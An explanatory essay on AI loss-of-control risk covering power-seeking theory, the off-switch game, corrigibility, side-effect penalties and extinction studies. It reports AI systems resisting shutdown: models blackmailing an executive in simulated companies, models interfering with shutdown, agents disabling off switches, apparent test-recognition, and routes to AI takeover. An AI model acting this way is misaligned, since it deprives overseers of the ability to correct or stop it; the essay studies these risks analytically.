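A wrong objective does less damage if people can switch the system off or retrain it once they notice the problem. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-seeking system would tend to protect itself, keep its goals as they are and acquire resources, unless its designers counteracted these tendencies. He rejected the argument, made by some people, that an AI would have no reason to resist correction unless somebody had programmed it to preserve itself.

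As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way to the café, so it has a reason to keep running even if it has no feelings about its own existence. It has a similar reason to avoid retraining. If engineers plan to make it fetch tea instead, it can predict that there will be less coffee, and it judges that result by its current goal.

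Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these are useful for a wide range of final goals. He called this instrumental convergence. An agent that harmed somebody to stay switched on for this reason would not be acting out of fear or hatred.

### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this idea. A smaller example than the paper's shows how it works. Suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running and then settle in state A or state B.

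```
start ──┬── shut down ─────────── S
        └── keep running ──┬───── A
                           └───── B
```

The agent stays forever in whichever final state it reaches, and it optimizes only its long-run average reward. Suppose the three final states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, which can be assigned in six ways.

| Reward for S | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
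| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep running |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Keep running |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Keep running |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep running |

Running is best in four of the six arrangements because it leaves two final states within reach, and either could have the highest reward. If running led to 99 possible final states, and all 100 rewards were different, shutting down would be best in only 1 per cent of the arrangements.

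In the theorem, "most" refers to a count of the ways to reassign a reward function's rewards to the states. For any reward function, if one set of final states contains a copy of another and the sets meet some further conditions on how they overlap, at least as many reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This count is not an estimate of how often engineers would build each kind of agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice.

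They also define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there, over a range of possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

$V_R^*$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards under reward function $R$. The discount rate $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent is still running and can choose between A and B has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

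An agent's best move isn't always the one that gives it more power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, but the second move is best for two thirds of random reward functions because going for more power would be a detour. The agent's time horizon also matters, since an agent that cares only about its next reward gains nothing from having more options afterwards.

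Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that care about the long run would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they stress that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorems cover agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and real trained systems are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned behaviour.

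### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad argues that people often run together three different claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

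Thorstad points out that Bostrom moves straight from the first claim to the second in his definition. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim is stronger still. Many people want a pay rise, but most wouldn't want to rule the world even if they expected to succeed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors.

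A system whose objective gave no weight to people would not share Thorstad's scruples about the bank. But instrumental convergence doesn't show that developers will build such a system, so the first step of the argument still needs separate support.

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem is that it supports the wrong premise. The theorem helps to answer critics of the power-seeking argument who might say that people could switch off a system that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that the system would try to take over.

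This objection matters less for the four-step argument, because the third step requires only that people fail to correct the system in time. An agent that cared about outages and had no interest in ruling anyone could still do a lot of damage if it blocked its own correction.

Another objection is that the problem might have an easy fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Engineers could then solve the problem by telling the agent about Dreamland.

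Nobody would expect this to work on a sophisticated agent, which would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them accordingly. But if so, we can't predict much about what the agent will do from the number of states. I think this is a serious problem for the counting argument, but much less of one for Russell's coffee robot, which has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because there is no coffee in either.

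Finally, Thorstad objects that a real agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he assigns to those two options would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of criminal rearrangements without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI trained in reasonably well-chosen situations might reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

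Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore about how well training works, which can't be determined from the theorem or the example of the old lady.

### What follows if nobody knows the agent's goals

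Other philosophers have asked how much one can predict about a rational agent without knowing its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives an imaginary superintelligence randomly selected desires and works out which choices it would favour. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

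A bias in this sense means only that the agent is more likely to make the choice than if it had picked at random, so it can be very slight. In a draft version titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow reports no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. He concludes that the biases he did find "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to an existential catastrophe.

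The biases can also conflict. Keeping more choices open can make the future less predictable, and Gallow said of one such case that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. Disempowering humanity is also a hard case, because it would close off some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, but it might also remove a major source of uncertainty.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal does not act irrationally, because by the time the goal is set back, the agent no longer has it. This may be right about an agent that simply drops a goal, but it seems less reassuring about one that learns on Monday that engineers will retrain it on Friday. Until Friday, the agent still has the old goal, and stopping the engineers would help achieve it.

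In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence than Thorstad or Gallow. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it could bring about, including gambles such as a 70 per cent chance of one outcome and a 30 per cent chance of another. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

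Tarsney proves that if one option lets a random agent do everything another option would and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually fits this description, because a surviving agent can typically get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and it can also do other things.

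But real options usually involve trade-offs, and then we may be unable to say which option gives the agent more power. Suppose four outcomes are possible. Option X lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option Y lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|
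| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants the power to avoid it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants the power to bring it about. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power could predict the choices of random agents in every such case.

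In a world like today's, even the most powerful people have to give things up for power, such as a quiet private life. This matters less for an agent that could get nearly everything. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other situation for every agent of this kind, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about a superhuman AI with a good chance of gaining such power than about one surrounded by rivals of similar strength.

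Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, so Thorstad's point about training still applies. One agent can also sometimes have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends who order a pizza together and are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one gets its preferred outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

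Even an AI that did seek power might not take everything. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, grants that a misaligned superintelligence would want resources, but argues that it might prefer to leave people productive. A patient ruler who takes part of the harvest each year can end up with more than a bandit who takes all of it once. This argument depends on people producing something the system can't get with fewer resources without them, and even if it holds, people would have lost control.

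### The off-switch game

An agent might have a reason not to disable its off switch if it thought people knew something it didn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this with one person and one robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass her oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or press the switch.

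Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is $0.6\times10+0.4\times(-20)=-2$.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, a rational person allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, so the expected value is $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$.

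Waiting is best. If $U$ is the value of the action to her, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\big\}.$$

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, here 6. The second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting, here 8. The smaller of the two is its incentive to wait, since that is its gain over its next best option. If the person is rational, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

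The robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off because it can learn from the person's decision. It would learn nothing from a shutdown caused by lightning, so it has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. The amount of error a robot would tolerate can be calculated with the same values of +10 and −20, assuming the person makes the wrong decision equally often whether the action is good or bad.

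| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is best if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

At 60 per cent confidence, a robot with a judge whose decisions are useless would switch itself off. In the next two rows, it would act without waiting for her decision. At 100 per cent confidence, it gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and any chance that she will make a mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch.

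This is fine if the robot is right. But suppose it is certain that the action is good when the true chance is only 60 per cent. It will act at once, and she will get −2 on average instead of the 6 she would have got by deciding for herself. The robot's mistaken certainty removes its incentive to let her decide, even though this is when she most needs the switch.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalizes the model to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also generalizes the model, and again finds that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants.

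In all of these models, the robot aims to satisfy human preferences, but the grid agent does not. It could be very unsure whether the company would approve of its thresholds and still have no reason to ask, because approval isn't part of its score. So the off-switch game shows why a helpful, uncertain agent would accept correction, but developers still have to work out how to build one.

### Corrigibility

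In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though its objective gives it a reason not to. It should tolerate shutdown and changes to its goals, and shouldn't deceive or manipulate its makers. It should also keep safety measures working, and make sure any systems it builds meet all these requirements too.

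One approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses a button. Suppose it expects 10 points for finishing its task. If shutting down earns 3 points, it has a reason to prevent shutdown. If shutting down earns 15, it has a reason to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

Setting the reward at exactly 10 removes both reasons, but only makes the agent indifferent. It wouldn't spend even a minute repairing a broken button, and might remove the button if that made its work slightly easier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe such an agent as, at best, indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

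The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a different solution, in which the agent has no preference between futures where it runs for different lengths of time. For example, a paperclip-making agent of this kind would prefer making 20 paperclips to making 10 if it ran for the same time either way, but it would have no preference between making 10 in one day and 20 in two.

Now suppose that disabling the off switch would take enough time that the agent would make one fewer paperclip. It would make 9 instead of 10 if it runs for one day, and 19 instead of 20 if it runs for two, so disabling the switch is worse for either running time. Disabling it would also raise the chance of running for two days, but the agent doesn't count that as a benefit, so it leaves the switch alone.

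Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between making 10 paperclips in one day and 20 in two would prefer 21 in two days to 10 in one, so a small bonus could tempt it to resist shutdown. Thornley's agent would still have no preference between those last two options.

Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly like this while still collecting rewards effectively. No one knows whether the method would work for a superhuman system. The proposal also deals with shutdown more directly than with retraining. If the agent could make an extra paperclip out of the switch, it would have a reason to take the switch apart even if it didn't care how long it ran.

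### Experiments in simulated companies

Language models don't have explicit utility functions, so researchers have also tested directly whether the models will act against people who plan to replace them. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they could read and send emails.

In the best-known scenario, the model's goal was to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some other models blackmailed him much less often.

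The researchers varied the set-up to find the cause. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to make some models misbehave. In a related scenario, where models could leak secret documents to a competitor, none did so when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the misbehaviour but didn't eliminate it.

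These experiments are much better evidence that models can behave this way than that they usually would. The researchers made the affair hard for the model to miss and left it few other ways to avoid shutdown. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might simply continue the story. The researchers acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived and said they knew of no such behaviour in real deployments at the time.

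Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that the scenario was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, though what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

Other researchers have reported that some models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down. Like the blackmail, this fits instrumental convergence, but it could also come from imitating human writing or from training that rewards finishing tasks no matter what.

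Later models have done better on the blackmail test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved in such scenarios. But it also wrote more often than earlier models that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that seemed to represent being in a test, misbehaviour rose in some cases, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

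## What makes damage impossible to undo

A system that resists correction does permanent harm only if people cannot repair the damage later. To repair it, people must be able to act, know that something is wrong, have means stronger than whatever keeps the damage in place, and have enough time to use those means.

After a blackout, the electricity company could restore its grid only if its engineers were safe, knew that the thresholds were wrong, had spare transformers and could keep the agent out of the control software, all at the same time. Spare transformers would not help if the engineers believed that the grid was fine. To save the patients in a hospital, the engineers would also have to restore power before its backup generator ran out of fuel.

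### How a system could prevent repair

A system that acts quickly leaves people less time to intervene, as Wiener feared, but speed alone doesn't make harm permanent. If a system changed every threshold on the grid in a second, the engineers could still restore them over the next month.

A system that runs in many copies is harder to remove, because it survives if people miss even one. Copies still need computers and electricity, which somebody has to supply. In *AI could possibly end humanity* (September 2026), Broad and Metz wrote that companies can simply shut off today's systems when they go rogue, though some experts worry that future systems will resist.

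An AI's off switch may also be too dangerous to use. If hospitals, water companies and banks all rely on the AI, switching it off could kill more people this year than leaving it on. People may have handed it this work themselves, as in gradual disempowerment. Delay makes the problem worse, because the people who know how to run the waterworks by hand retire.

People who get their news and measurements through an AI system may never learn that it is doing harm. They might also disagree about the evidence for so long that nobody acts. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) expect a loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over social life, the economy and decisions. A gradual loss gives people more time to respond, but there may be no obvious moment to do so.

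A system can destroy things that nobody can rebuild, such as human lives, species and knowledge that nobody wrote down. This damage would remain even if the system broke down the next day. By contrast, a system that keeps people powerless by watching and misleading them has to go on doing so, and they might recover if it ever failed.

### Small risks that people take repeatedly

Mathematicians call a state absorbing if a process can enter it but never leave. Human extinction is the clearest example. If each decision has a probability $p$ of leading to an absorbing state, the probability of having entered it after $n$ decisions is

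$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each decision carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk of irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent, after 1,000 decisions, and over 99 per cent after 5,000.

The formula assumes that the risk never changes and that each decision is independent of the others. Neither assumption fits AI very well, because people learn from failures, systems become more capable, and copies of one model may all share the same flaw. The result depends heavily on which of these effects is strongest.

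| How the risk behaves | Chance of entering the state within 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| 0.1% for every decision, independently | 63% |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves every 100 decisions | 18% |
| Starts at 0.1% and doubles every 250 decisions | 98% |
| 10% chance of a flaw that makes the risk 1% per decision, otherwise no risk | 10% |

In the second row, the total stays at about 18 per cent no matter how many more decisions people make. A society can therefore take risks forever without making disaster certain, if it reduces those risks fast enough.

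In the last row, the average risk of the first decision is still 0.1 per cent, but a good record is now reassuring. After 500 safe decisions, the chance that the system has the flaw falls from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. This reasoning works only if later decisions resemble the earlier ones. A record of 500 safe decisions about office heating would be weak evidence that the same system could safely control a power station.

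Learning also requires failures that people survive. If a flaw causes nine recoverable failures for every permanent one, and engineers fix it completely after the first recoverable failure, the chance that a permanent failure comes first is one in ten. But Yudkowsky and Soares fear that such a flaw would appear only in systems powerful enough to do permanent harm, in which case there might be no recoverable failures to learn from.

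Stix and colleagues think society will probably enter a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. They argue that an ordinary malfunction could be the trigger even if developers had solved misalignment. People would therefore have to keep preventing a loss of control for as long as the vulnerability lasted. The researchers recommend limits on what systems can do, close monitoring and emergency plans, which might steadily reduce the risk.

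### The value of waiting

Economists have studied the related question of when to make an irreversible choice. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that irreversibility can be a reason to wait even for someone who cares only about the average result.

Suppose an irreversible project has a 70 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −15. Starting at once has an expected value of $0.7\times10+0.3\times(-15)=2.5$, so it looks worthwhile. But if people could wait to find out whether the project is good, losing 1 either way by waiting, they would start only if it was good, and the expected value would be $0.7\times10-1=6$. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

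If people could cancel a bad project after losing only 2, starting at once would be worth $0.7\times10+0.3\times(-2)=6.4$, slightly more than waiting. The value of waiting also depends on what people learn in the meantime. If the project could not be cancelled and their investigation gave the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth about 2.55, hardly more than starting at once.

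A developer deciding whether to release a powerful system faces a similar choice, but without reliable numbers. A year's delay might be worth a great deal, but only if researchers used it to find out whether the system was safe. If a rival would release a similar system anyway, one developer's delay might not keep the choice open.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as deaths from a disease the system would have helped to cure. Michael Vermeer, who led a RAND Corporation study of extinction risk, opposes shutting down AI development as a precaution. He argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people shouldn't forgo the benefits of AI to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Option value is a weaker reason for caution than the one he rejects, since it supports postponing the benefits rather than giving them up for good.

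### Agents that avoid irreversible changes

An AI agent may have no reason to keep people's options open. The electricity company wants to be able to restore last month's code, but the grid agent gets a better score if the company can't. Some researchers have therefore tried to give agents a reason to avoid irreversible changes, without listing everything the agents mustn't break.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward. The agent receives $r-\beta d$, where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures the agent's effect on the world, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, a robot crossing a room will walk around a vase, which takes little extra time. It will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the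 penalty.

Their measure, relative reachability, compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $s'$ is the baseline and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, $R(s;x)$ is the probability that the agent would eventually reach $x$ from $s$ if it tried.

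Suppose a room contains three vases, each either intact or broken, so there are eight possible arrangements. An agent that starts with three intact vases can reach all eight. If it breaks one, it can reach only four, and the penalty, which is the share of arrangements it can no longer reach, is 4/8. If it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 7/8. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline of three intact vases, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases. Under that measure, an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the others.

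Krakovna and colleagues tested such penalties in small grid worlds. In one, a box stood between the agent and its goal. Agents with the crude penalty pushed the box into a corner, where it stayed stuck. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route that let them move the box back later.

The choice of baseline mattered just as much. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. Another agent, whose baseline was a world in which it had never acted, earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to be smashed. This restored the baseline, in which the vase would have broken. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and allowing for delayed effects, avoided both problems.

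*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalizes an agent for actions that change how well it could achieve a set of other goals, instead of using a list of states. The penalty is meant to keep later correction useful, because giving an agent the right goal does little good if the agent has already made that goal impossible. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, even randomly chosen goals worked in simple environments, where agents still earned their main reward and avoided side effects that nobody had specified.

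#### Where these penalties fail

A penalty for irreversible changes doesn't always stop an AI from disabling its off switch. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, with inaction as the baseline, some agents penalized only for losing options disabled their off switch, presumably because this gave them more options. Agents that were also penalized for gaining options left the switch alone, but a penalty on gains can also discourage useful changes.

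Another weakness of relative reachability is that it measures what the agent could restore, not what people could. An agent that took over the grid would lose no reachability as long as it could hand the grid back, even if it never did.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats has no effect worth penalising. Their exact method also requires the agent to work out whether it can reach every state from every other state, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid world.

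*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids that calculation by using scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The penalty depends on how far the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for a cautious default. The penalty's weight rises after a bad outcome and falls after safe ones. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, this keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes to a chosen target. In coding tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had made misaligned.

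This approach seems better suited to mistakes that people can repair, because the guarantee limits only an average and the penalty becomes stricter only after something has gone wrong. One bad outcome in a thousand may be acceptable if the result is faulty code, but not if the result cannot be undone.

### How hard it would be to cause extinction

In the May 2025 RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and didn't try to predict whether it would attempt to.

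The table below gives their conclusions, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Scenario | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but the researchers cannot rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet with very potent greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it |

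Much of the difficulty in causing human extinction is killing the last survivors. In Scientific American, Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would try to stay isolated, so an AI would need a way other than disease to reach them.

The researchers identified four things that an AI would need:

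- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. But the report concludes that none of the three scenarios would plausibly end in extinction unless an actor was seeking it. This counts against the idea that an indifferent system might wipe people out with these methods as a side effect, though a system could still seek extinction as a means to something else.

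The study is less informative about other routes to extinction. A system that slowly took over land, water and energy for its own projects wouldn't need a weapon that could kill everyone at once. The conclusion about nuclear war could also change. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* notes that the researchers based it on present safeguards, which would matter less if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions.

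A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* was less confident that people would survive a nuclear war. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the commission thought nuclear war and the resulting famine could cause extinction within 75 years, as could malicious use of AI, particularly to create biological weapons. It considered both unlikely. Its AI scenario involves people misusing AI, so it helps little in judging the danger from a misaligned system.

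#### Taking control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND overestimated what an AI would need to do to cause extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI could likewise take control first and cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

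The German occupation of the Netherlands shows how few deaths a takeover might require, but it was not permanent. The Dutch could not remove the occupiers on their own. Allied armies freed them within five years because the occupiers did not control the rest of the world. If an AI controlled the whole world, nobody outside its control would be left to help.

### Whether people usually recover

History gives some reason to expect recovery from anything short of extinction. The Black Death killed a large share of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the population eventually recovered. Germany and Japan were rich countries again within a few decades of the Second World War. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Jonathan Welburn takes a similar view of AI. His worst case is a society in which the owners of capital have all the new technology, wealth and decision-making power.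 He thinks this could do harm for generations but wouldn't necessarily be permanent.

This record is good evidence about disasters like those in the past, but it can't show that humanity would survive a much larger one, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. A smaller disaster could also leave survivors more exposed to the next one. The RAND researchers warn that, after a collapse, a viable population might still face a high risk of extinction from a later natural catastrophe.

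A population can survive without getting back what it lost. Millions of descendants of the peoples of the Aztec and Inca empires are alive today, but neither empire ever returned. If humanity lost its power to AI in the same way, people could keep growing in number and still never recover that power.

Past recoveries were also easier because whatever caused the damage did not work to prevent them. The plague bacterium could not plan to stop survivors from rebuilding, and the armies that defeated Germany and Japan later helped those countries recover. Carlsmith's comparison with a plane crash suggests that a capable AI system might keep working against recovery.

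Rulers have always found it hard to keep control forever. Empires have fallen to rebellions, rival powers and succession disputes. An AI system could avoid some of these problems, because software doesn't grow old and an exact copy can replace it. It would still need working chips and electricity. As long as it depended on people for those, they would have some power over it, provided they knew this and could act together.

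## How the risk compares with nuclear weapons, pathogens and automated systems

Rendall and colleagues see several dangers in a race to build superhuman AI. A country might fall behind its rival, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the technology itself. They regard only the last as new, since the first two are familiar from earlier arms races. One possible explanation is that earlier dangerous technologies did harm only when people directed them, whereas a capable AI agent could act without direction. That description of earlier technologies is truer of nuclear weapons than of most others.

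### Nuclear weapons and people who can refuse

A nuclear attack normally requires people to decide on it, pass on the order and carry it out, and any of them can refuse. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he didn't, because five missiles seemed too few for an American attack, the satellite system was new, and ground radars detected nothing. It took 23 minutes for him to know he was right, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the false alarm.

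Even if Petrov had reported the false alarm as a real attack, other checks might have prevented a war. When he received an award in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would launch on data from a single system. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes an interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior general in the Soviet rocket forces, that partly supports this. He said that satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not consider it confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. In Petrov's case, the radar would have shown no missiles. But Soviet leaders at the time feared a surprise attack, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to a report of one.

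Dead Hand (officially Perimeter), the Soviet system for striking back if the country's leaders were dead, depended less on people. Korobushin said that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger it. It would then launch special rockets, which would send launch codes to all the remaining missiles without anybody pushing a button.

In other accounts, a person remained part of the process. The journalist David Hoffman wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Perimeter was partly automatic and that a handful of duty officers in a deep bunker might have made the final decision. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites a report in *Wired* that a single man in a bunker would have had the launch button. If these accounts are right, the Soviet Union left the decision to very few people, who would have had nobody left to consult.

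Even by Korobushin's account, people had to switch Perimeter on, and were to do so only in a crisis. This protected against an accident in quiet times, but a crisis is also when false alarms are most dangerous. A Communist Party defence official at the same interview said his department had considered the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period".

Governments now say they will keep people in charge. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists such statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but these countries have not agreed on definitions or on how to enforce the principle. Rendall and colleagues suspect that automation could still appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. A human decision is also a poor safeguard if the person approves whatever the computer reports, as Petrov's orders required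 him to do.

People control both the production and use of nuclear weapons. According to Nielsen, Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and at least two people later came up with plausible designs of their own. Nobody is known to have built such a bomb, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get. AI may not have a lasting bottleneck of this kind. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and they note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

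### Harm that spreads without direction

Pathogens can spread and kill without human direction. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Health workers ended it with vaccination, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Their advantages included an effective vaccine, symptoms that were easy to recognise and a virus that infected only humans.

In the same year, a strain of H1N1 influenza almost identical to strains from about 1950 spread around the world. Flu viruses normally change a great deal over decades, so many researchers think this one had been kept frozen and was released through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Nobody managed to contain it, and its descendants circulated until 2009, when another flu virus displaced them.

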